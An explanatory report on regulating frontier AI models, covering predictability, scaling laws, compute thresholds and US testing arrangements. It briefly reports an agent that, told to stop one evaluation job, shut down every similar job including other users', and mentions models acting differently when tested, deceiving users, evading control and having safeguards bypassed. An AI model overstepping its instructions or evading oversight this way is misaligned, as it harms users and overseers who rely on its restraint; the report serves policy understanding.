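# Regulating partly unpredictable frontier AI models through testing, transparency and accountability

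## What can and cannot be predicted about a frontier AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can write software, summarise a contract or answer questions about chemistry. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell access to such models to businesses and the public. Governments have begun to regulate them, mostly by asking for tests before release, published information about risks, and someone to be held responsible when things go wrong. All these demands are harder to meet because the companies that build frontier models can predict some things about them very well and others hardly at all. Nobody can comply with a rule that requires predictions of the second kind.

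### How developers make a model

Ordinary software does what a programmer wrote, so if a bank's payment system rounds a sum the wrong way, someone can find the line of code that did it. A frontier model's behaviour can't be traced to a line of code in this way because it comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly the parts of a large network act on one another.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers arrive at those numbers. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and code, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model predicts pieces of this material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months and involves billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The computing for a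 leading model costs about $500 million. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but works poorly as an assistant.

Post-training turns the model into a product. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and reward the kinds of answers people prefer. In mathematics and programming, they also reward answers that pass an automatic check for correctness. They then add standing instructions, filters, and software that lets the model search the web or run programs. Developers choose the data, rewards and instructions, but no one specifies at any stage what the model will do when a customer asks a particular question. They find out how it behaves by running it.

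Training can give a model habits that its developer did not predict. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in late 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and it rose further with later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to the training of one optional personality, "Nerdy". In 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited, the reward for sounding nerdy scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its uses of "goblin". As creature words became more common in training under the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions, and some of those answers then entered later training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training when staff found the cause, so the company resorted to instructing the model not to mention the creatures.

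The habit of mentioning goblins harmed nobody, and staff could catch it because "goblin" is a rare word and easy to count. A tendency to flatter users or cut corners in code could spread the same way, but no keyword search would find it.

### Training loss

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate the outcomes that matter, such as performance and safety. Its main example is a set of six self-driving systems that all score 62.5% on average. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger can use a map or a weather forecast to decide which trips to avoid. The failures of two others follow no simple rule, which makes that decision much harder.

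With frontier models, too, a lot depends on which outcome one wants to predict. Developers do best with training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. In its simplest form the scaling law for loss is

$$L(C) = E + kC^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the computing power that goes into training, $E$ is a floor that no amount of computing removes, and $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to smaller training runs. Take $\alpha = 0.05$ for illustration. Ten times the computing then closes about 11% of the gap between the loss and its floor, and the next tenfold increase closes 11% of what remains.

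According to Bengio and colleagues, this kind of relationship has held as models grew by six orders of magnitude, but they call scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees". Detecting the regularity also takes skill. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to very small models and varied how many training configurations (learning rates and similar settings) they tried at each size. They saw no law with 4 configurations and got an accurate one only with 256.

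Nobody can tell from a model's loss whether it can find a flaw in a bank's software, which is a problem for regulators. Models with the same loss and the same training data tend to have the same capabilities, as Lourie and colleagues note, but it can be hard to know in advance what those capabilities are.

### Scores on families of tasks

The next most predictable quantity is an average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions of one type, but the record is mixed. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly with falling loss on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped. On one task, scores followed a clean trend in one research group's set-up but went up and down in another's.

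Better methods have since weakened that result. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a small neural network that forecasts a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and detailed loss data. Over 66 tasks, its average error was about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual curve-fitting. Forecasts of average accuracy are therefore now fairly good when the task already exists and someone has been tracking the model's progress.

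Predictions are less reliable for post-training, which Bengio and colleagues find has accounted for a growing share of recent gains. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the gains from reward-based training with an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested how far such curves can be extrapolated and found them highly reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, with more scatter in coding and planning. That is a short range, because the industry has been multiplying its total training compute by about five each year. Post-training also makes models differ more from one another, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points to large differences among models trained with similar amounts of compute.

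Averages over many benchmarks are easier to predict than single benchmark scores. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that general capabilities tend not to jump. But the rate of progress can change. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the analysis *Over eight months of progress in two* used an index combining many benchmarks to conclude that the company had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months.

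### The appearance of a particular capability

Regulators mostly worry about specific abilities rather than averages, such as whether the next model could help a novice make a pathogen. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews the debate in 2022 and 2023 over whether anyone could forecast such abilities. Jason Wei and colleagues had listed 137 "emergent" abilities, absent in small models and present in large ones, which nobody could have predicted by extending the trend. In three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

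Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the leaps came from how the answers were scored. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right independently with probability $p$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^5$. When only perfect answers count, steady progress from 0.5 to 0.9 per digit therefore looks like a leap from 3% to 59%. With partial credit for each correct digit, the score rises steadily from 50% to 90%.

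All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the reported jumps in performance, but later work found that some remain even when models get partial credit. Partial credit can also mislead, as Berti and colleagues point out. A model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models at each of many sizes, varying only the random starting point. Around the size where a breakthrough seemed to happen, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had acquired the skill and one that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but a single run at each size could make the change look sudden. Companies do not train their largest models hundreds of times. If large models work the same way, a company might correctly forecast the odds of a dangerous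 capability and still not know whether the one model it trains will have it.

A capability can also appear after training ends. Models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A tester who had not thought of that prompt would have concluded that the models lacked the skill. Bengio and colleagues conclude that researchers still cannot reliably predict when a given capability will appear.

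### Conduct in a particular situation

The hardest thing to predict is how a model will handle a specific request in a specific company's systems at a given time, and this is usually what a customer or an injured party cares about. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, running each task five times. It scored consistency as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed, so a model that always succeeds or always fails on a task gets 1, and a model that succeeds half the time gets 0. Consistency was only modest even in the newest models, and for many of them rewording an instruction without changing its meaning changed the result. However, newer models' stated confidence matches their success rate more closely, and they break the rules of their task less often.

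Models seem to become less predictable on longer tasks. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to models at least 30 times and split the errors into a consistent part (the same wrong answer each time) and a random part. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the random share became. The commercial models they used date from 2025, so the exact levels are probably out of date, and a model can have a larger random share while making fewer errors overall. Still, a tester who runs a long task once and sees no problem has learned little about whether one would appear in another run.

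Researchers are working on predicting how a model will perform on individual tasks. The method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates how much each task demands of various general abilities and uses the ratings to forecast a model's success on new tasks. This helps predict whether a model can do a job, but not whether it will do something else instead.

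### Capability and propensity

A model's capability is what it can do when testers push it to do its best, while its propensity is what it tends to do in a given situation without that push. A model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email but almost never do so unasked, so a regulator who measures only capability or only propensity will misjudge it.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. For a capability, the chance of success only goes up:

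$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the sharpness of the transition, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The formula for a propensity multiplies two such curves, one rising and one falling, which gives a hill-shaped curve. For example, a model might be offered a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The middle offer is worth the most on average, at $15. A model that is too cautious takes the $10 and one that is too reckless tries for the $500, so a model picks the middle offer only if its propensity for risk falls within a certain range.

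Researchers nudged six families of models towards or away from traits such as risk aversion and answering questions they don't know the answer to. Measurements of a trait on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. This is encouraging but limited, because the benchmarks they built were easy multiple-choice questions, which are very different from testing whether a model will conceal a mistake from its employer. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

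### What the word "tool" settles

Calling a model a tool means that the people who make, sell and use it are responsible for the results. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes this view in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He calls models "tools of global and national strategic consequence" and compares them with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, whose makers have to meet safety standards.

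The word fits less well when the model works as an agent, with software that lets it plan, operate a computer and carry on over many steps with little supervision. *Claude Mythos system card preview* quotes an incident from the report that Anthropic published with that model. A researcher asked an earlier version to shut down one evaluation job that was no longer useful. Despite specific warnings to be careful, it shut down all similar jobs, including every other user's. Unlike a person guiding a chainsaw through each cut, the researcher gave a one-sentence instruction and then saw the outcome.

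Longer tasks make the problem worse. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and nothing corrects its errors, it completes a 100-step task without error about 37% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own, because an assistant's user checks the work before it takes effect. People therefore remain responsible for an agent, but more of the responsibility belongs with those who decided what it could access and who would check it. Unpredictability also makes it harder to prove what caused a harm.

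### Bounding a risk without foreseeing each case

Society already uses products whose effects nobody can fully predict, such as medicines. Doctors cannot say which patients will react badly to a new drug, but regulators approve it if trials show that bad reactions are rare enough for the benefit. They also set a dose, name the people who should not take it, and collect reports after it goes on sale. Trials can show that a reaction is rare without predicting individual cases. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain reaction, the true rate is very probably below 1 in 1,000. This evidence comes from long, skeptical testing. According to Amodei, regulators assume that candidate drugs often fail and often have serious safety problems, and a typical candidate spends seven or eight years in the pipeline. He thinks this system is too slow for the drugs that AI will help discover.

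A drug that hasn't been through trials is unpredictable in the sense that should worry a regulator, because nobody can set an upper limit on the harm, even though its chemistry may be no more unusual than an approved drug's. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* applies this idea to AI. Operators would run a system only in conditions where they can estimate the chance of harm with some confidence, and would have it refuse a task when that chance exceeds a set threshold.

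The comparison with drug trials is imperfect because trial patients resemble later patients, while a model's test questions may look little like its real work, and some users will deliberately try to make it fail. Every copy of a model also has the same flaw, whereas a bad drug reaction harms one patient at a time. A limit on how often a model fails therefore needs to be paired with a limit on how much harm one failure can do, such as by restricting which accounts an agent can open, how much money it can move, and which actions it can take without a person's approval. A spending limit that the bank enforces works just as well against a failure nobody predicted.

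## Deciding what to regulate and which developers to cover

A spending limit protects the customer who sets it, but not a hospital whose computers a stranger breaks into using the same model. The hospital never bought the model and had no say in how anyone used it. Anyone designing regulation therefore has to decide whether the law should put duties on the companies that build models and, if so, on which ones.

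### The argument for regulating models

The case for special rules rests on four premises: nobody can predict a frontier model's behaviour from its design, some of the harm falls on third parties, the developer has most of the information about the model, and competition rewards developers for rushing. Each premise faces a serious objection.

Existing law is probably enough for most of what goes wrong with a model, such as a botched contract summary, and that is a good reason to keep new rules narrow. Someone has to test a model because its weights don't reveal how it will behave, but the law can deal with failures that no one predicted. If a product injures someone, for example, a court can ask whether it was defective. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that many foreseeable bad uses of AI, such as identity fraud, are already illegal.

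Courts can also make a developer pay for harm to outsiders, which gives it a reason to be careful. But compensation does little for people who are killed, and a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a release carries a 1% chance of doing $50 billion of damage, and the developer is worth $5 billion. The expected damage is $500 million, but the expected cost to the developer is at most $50 million, so its owners can ignore nine tenths of the risk.

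This is why American proposals concentrate on very large harms. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

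The economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and most of it never reaches officials. AI regulators similarly know less about a model than its developer does and less about its uses than customers do, so their rules may forbid useful things and miss dangerous ones. David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that controlling technology is also hard to time. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do, and by the time they know, too much depends on it for change to be easy.

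In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and $100 million of computing to train. That month, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning (training by reward) and to longer reasoning before it answered. A small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill almost certainly would not have covered it.

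Hayek's point applies most strongly to rules about how to build a model, since officials would need to know the right answer in advance. It applies much less to rules that make developers test and disclose, because these reduce the regulator's ignorance. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard reducing that ignorance as arguably the chief task of frontier regulation for now. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which also favours disclosure over detailed standards.

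Developers have a commercial incentive to rush, because one that spends three more months on testing loses three months of sales, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never hear about the testing. Customers punish unreliable products, but only for faults that affect them. A bank choosing a model for its call centre has no commercial reason to care whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen. Delay can also harm the public. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British AI policy, notes that users may capture most of the economic value of AI, in which case the public would bear much of the loss from a delay. It also warns that strict British rules could deny people in Britain the technology without much reducing the risk worldwide.

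Governments intervene even without a statute. Sexton (2026) reports in *Check Before Launch* that in June 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had its safeguards bypassed by another company, which told officials. The US government then issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide, and later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. Testing by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) was voluntary, and Sexton puts the centre's budget at $15 million, about 3% of the computing cost of one leading model.

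Sexton concludes that vetting should be mandatory, as it is for cars, medicines and nuclear power. Officials already have such power, and a law could at least specify when they may use it, although a follower of Hayek could cite the same episode as proof that they should not have it. The four premises make a good case for a narrow duty to test for severe harms and report the results, but a much weaker case for requiring a licence to build any large model.

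### Uses, models or companies

A legislature can attach duties to what people do with AI, to the model, or to the company that builds it. The EU's AI Act covers both uses and models. It regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025).

Rules about how AI is used leave developers free to experiment, but they can still be burdensome. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that make decisions with a material effect on someone's access to a job, a loan or health care. It defined "decision" so broadly that, on Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Use-based rules also assign the most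 serious problems to people who can't solve them. An employer can check whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly, but has little chance of discovering that the underlying model deceives its users.

Rules about models put the duty on the developer, as drug law puts it on the manufacturer. But unlike a drug, a model can change after release. Its developer can connect it to new software or let it use more computation per answer, which makes it hard to say when it has become a new model. Some risks also come from how a developer operates rather than from any one model. For example, a developer might fail to vet its staff, or let a foreign government steal a valuable training method.

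Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore prefer rules about companies, like those in banking, where a failure in a firm's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Regulators can track a company's spending more easily than the technical details of its models, and a high threshold exempts small companies. A developer might split itself into subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but courts and bank regulators have long experience of treating companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that dangerous capabilities could spread to companies well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to this.

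LawAI, a legal research institute, disagrees. In comments on a draft Californian report, it preferred thresholds based on computing power, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they appear, because a legislature can use one large model to decide that a law covers a company and then regulate how the whole company manages risk. The FRONTIER Act takes roughly this approach.

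### The thresholds

All the main laws start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The American texts then sort companies by financial criteria.

| Law and tier | Training compute | Size of company, including affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ | No test |
| FRONTIER Act: large frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending |
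| FRONTIER Act: very large frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending |
| SB 53: frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ | No test |
| SB 53: large frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose model | More than 10²³, as a guide | No test |
| EU AI Act: model with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵, as a presumption | No test |

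The FRONTIER Act would add duties as developers get larger, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Every frontier developer would publish a report with each new or substantially changed model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A large developer would also publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly outside audit. A very large developer would also undergo continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses for this work.

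A company has to meet both the spending and sales thresholds to move up a tier. A laboratory that has spent $5 billion but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however capable its model. The spending figures cover three years, so $1 billion comes to about $333 million a year, a third of the rate in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule.

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, classifies developers as large based only on revenue, with a threshold of $500 million according to JD Supra. A company with $100 million in annual revenue and $1 billion in annual AI spending would be large under the federal bill but not under SB 53.

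The EU's 10²⁵ line works differently because a developer can contest it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer may argue, with benchmark results or forecasts, that its model does not match the most advanced ones. It bears the burden of proof, can't cite its safeguards as evidence, and must keep meeting its duties while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the line for the same duties if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The rules apply regardless of company size, so a small firm whose model crosses 10²⁵ has the same legal duties as Google.

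A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting this duty when the developer commits resources to pre-training.

### Calculating training compute

For a large language model of the usual design, the Commission gives the approximation

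$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $C$ is training compute, $P$ is the number of parameters (essentially the model's weights) and $D$ is the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model reads in training. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to predict each token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

The Commission intends this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, so it defines $P$ as the total number of parameters. Many recent models are sparse and use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, using the number of active parameters in the formula gives the number of operations the chips perform.

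Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{13}) = 7.2 \times 10^{25}$$

The model's training compute is over seven times the EU threshold but below the American one. If the model had 2 trillion parameters in total and someone used that figure by mistake, the estimate would be 3.6 × 10²⁶ and the model would wrongly appear to cross both thresholds.

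An inspector can check the result against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. At half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take about 34 days to perform 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

If the developer then adds 4 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.12 × 10²⁶ and the model crosses the American threshold. The FRONTIER Act counts reinforcement learning, and so does SB 53, under the definition given in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Two years ago this would have made little difference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued against counting fine-tuning, partly because it used so little computing compared with pre-training. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry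 observers put everything after pre-training at 10% to 20% of the total, compared with 36% in this example.

When a total is this close to the threshold, whether the model crosses it also depends on how compute is counted. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and the developer may discard most of them. The Commission counts discarded material when a developer generates private training data, but the American definitions do not specify whether discarded attempts count. If discarded attempts used half of the 4 × 10²⁵ and the developer left them out, the total would fall to 9.2 × 10²⁵, below the 10²⁶ threshold. The Commission also accepts estimates within 30%. With that tolerance, a reported 1.12 × 10²⁶ could mean anything from 0.78 to 1.46 × 10²⁶, so it would not show whether the model had crossed 10²⁶.

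### How risky models slip under a threshold

Even a perfect count measures the computing a developer put into a model rather than what the model can do. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given capability, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) stresses. If that amount halved every year, for example, a capability that requires 1.12 × 10²⁶ operations today would drop below the American threshold in about two months and below the EU threshold in about three and a half years.

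Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher", is a quicker route. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing an existing model can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. Suppose another company trains a 100-billion-parameter student on 10 trillion tokens, 2 trillion of which it generates privately with the 400-billion-parameter model. Training the student takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The Commission also counts the roughly 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations used to generate the tokens, but not the compute used to train the teacher. The student's total is therefore 7.6 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold, even though its teacher was eleven times over that threshold.

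A developer can also use less computing in training and more on each answer, by letting the model generate longer reasoning or try many times. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most economical amount of computing per answer usually cuts the computing needed for training by a factor of about 100. That would bring the 1.12 × 10²⁶ model down to roughly 10²⁴. They caution that the experiments behind such estimates were not designed to measure these savings. The answers would be far too expensive for a customer service line, but perhaps not for a criminal who needs only a few good ones. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU AI Act, a revoked US order and the UK's emerging code, and found that none of their thresholds accounts for the computing used to produce answers.

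Open weights cause a different problem, because anyone can download them, train away the safeguards and run the result on their own machines, where no cloud company can notice. The person who removes the safeguards usually falls below the regulatory thresholds, even though the original developer may be well over all of them. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. SB 53 counts someone as a frontier developer only if they themselves use, or intend to use, enough computing to cross its threshold. In the EU, someone who modifies a model normally becomes responsible as its provider only after using more than a third of its original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the example model, that is 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than anyone needs to remove safeguards.

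A fixed compute threshold covers more ordinary models over time. Around the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed 10²⁵ operations and no known model exceeded 10²⁶, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 models would exceed 10²⁶ by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models would pass the EU threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and governments.

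Raising the compute threshold would exempt ordinary models, but it would also exempt more distilled and efficient ones. The FRONTIER Act would require a review of its thresholds at least every two years, but it would only let the regulator raise them. If more efficient training made models dangerous at 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

### What could replace training compute

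Regulators could instead measure capability directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. A study for the Commission in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining many benchmarks into a few underlying measures of capability and using those to identify the most advanced models. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act in the US would also define frontier models by what they can do, and would include systems that combine several models. Including these systems would help cover small models that are dangerous only when they work together.

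Capability is a better guide to danger than compute, but nobody can measure capability until there is a model to test. Developers plan their computing before training begins, so a compute threshold can give a regulator months of warning. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a capability threshold can also discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law.

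Regulators could also decide which models to cover by counting users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests using the number of commercial users as a sign that many businesses depend on a model, and *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely a model is used. A threshold based on users would cover a biased model that millions of people consult, however little compute was used to train it, but would miss a model with only a hundred users even if one of them was using it to build a weapon.

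Since each measure misses something different, regulators should use each for a different purpose. A compute threshold works as an early screen, and developers whose models cross it should have to notify the government and test the model. Regulators can then use test results to decide which models need stricter treatment, and company spending to decide which developers must maintain audits and security across the whole business. Regulators should be able to raise or lower these thresholds, and should hold the regular reviews that Erben and colleagues recommend.

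They also need a power like the Commission's to designate models below the threshold. Otherwise, the distilled student in the example would escape the stricter duties, however capable it was. Using that power depends on somebody testing such models, because their developers do not have to notify anyone. In the EU, a scientific panel can alert the Commission.

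## Finding out which rules already apply

A company that releases a frontier model worldwide in December 2026 must obey frontier-model laws in the European Union, California and South Korea, and rules on public AI services in China. The US federal government and Britain have passed no equivalent statute. Both test models before release, but generally only if the developer agrees. The US government has the most influence over the leading developers because most of them are American, but it relies largely on their promises.

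In the United States, whether a document binds companies depends more on its legal form than on its title. A statute can impose duties on private companies. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can bind a company only through a power that existing law grants. An agreement between companies and the president creates no legal duty unless its terms make it a contract.

### The US move from light touch to testing agreements

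On 20 January 2025, President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's main order on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An AI Action Plan followed in July with three executive orders, which Akin Gump, a law firm, summarises in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. One order directed agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy and ideological neutrality, and the others promoted data centres and AI exports. None of the three called for developers to test for severe risks.

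Government testing continued after the change of policy. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI dating from August 2024, and according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, it renegotiated them to suit the new administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre will conduct pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that it can also test models after release, and that developers may provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can use these versions to find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

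The centre's director, Chris Fall, justified the agreements by citing the need to measure frontier AI's implications for national security. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not let the public see the testing and left out other frontier companies. The May signings brought in more companies, though Meta was not among the five.

### Executive Order 14409

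Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), first rejects stifling innovation through "overly burdensome regulation", then acknowledges that advanced AI raises new national security concerns. To address these concerns, it provides for a review that is voluntary for developers.

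The review begins with a classified set of benchmarks for cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. If the model will, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, and they can jointly choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, mainly to protect critical infrastructure. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need this help.

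Press accounts, including *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), describe the 30 days of government access as coming before public release. Under the order, they come before release to the trusted partners. If a developer plans to give its partners a model six weeks before the public launch, the government's access could start about ten weeks before the launch. A developer that planned on 30 days could then be about six weeks late in providing access.

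The benchmarks cover only hacking. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service sees this focus as part of a wider shift from concern about whether AI systems reflect human values to protecting systems from attack. It also warns that the scheme will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order provides no new funding, and the sensitive model details it gathers in federal systems could attract attackers.

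The order's section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or any other requirement for government permission before release, but the government has other powers. The export controls that suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 that month also covered its Mythos 5, according to Forlini, and lasted until the company had strengthened security. Officials then worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. A developer deciding whether to decline a voluntary review would surely consider what had happened to Anthropic.

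### A testing framework that the public cannot read

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, they met the deadline. On 4 August officials went through the framework in Washington with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Forlini reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Forlini also heard it described as a current draft, but could not establish whether it was final. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework.

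Outsiders know about the framework's contents only from leaks. Nolan reports that it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers are to submit models that are nearly ready to launch for review by officials from several agencies. During the review, the model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees would have limited access. If that is right, the framework would restrict internal deployment (a company's use of its own unreleased models), which earlier governance proposals often overlooked.

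Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. This spares their developers a review, but it also leaves out the Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI releases that worry US officials most. Some people in the industry fear that customers will prefer closed models because those models look government-approved.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who is wary of regulation, complained that a "de facto licensing regime" was being created in secret. Thierer and the nonprofit want very different policies, but neither can check whether the government treats companies alike.

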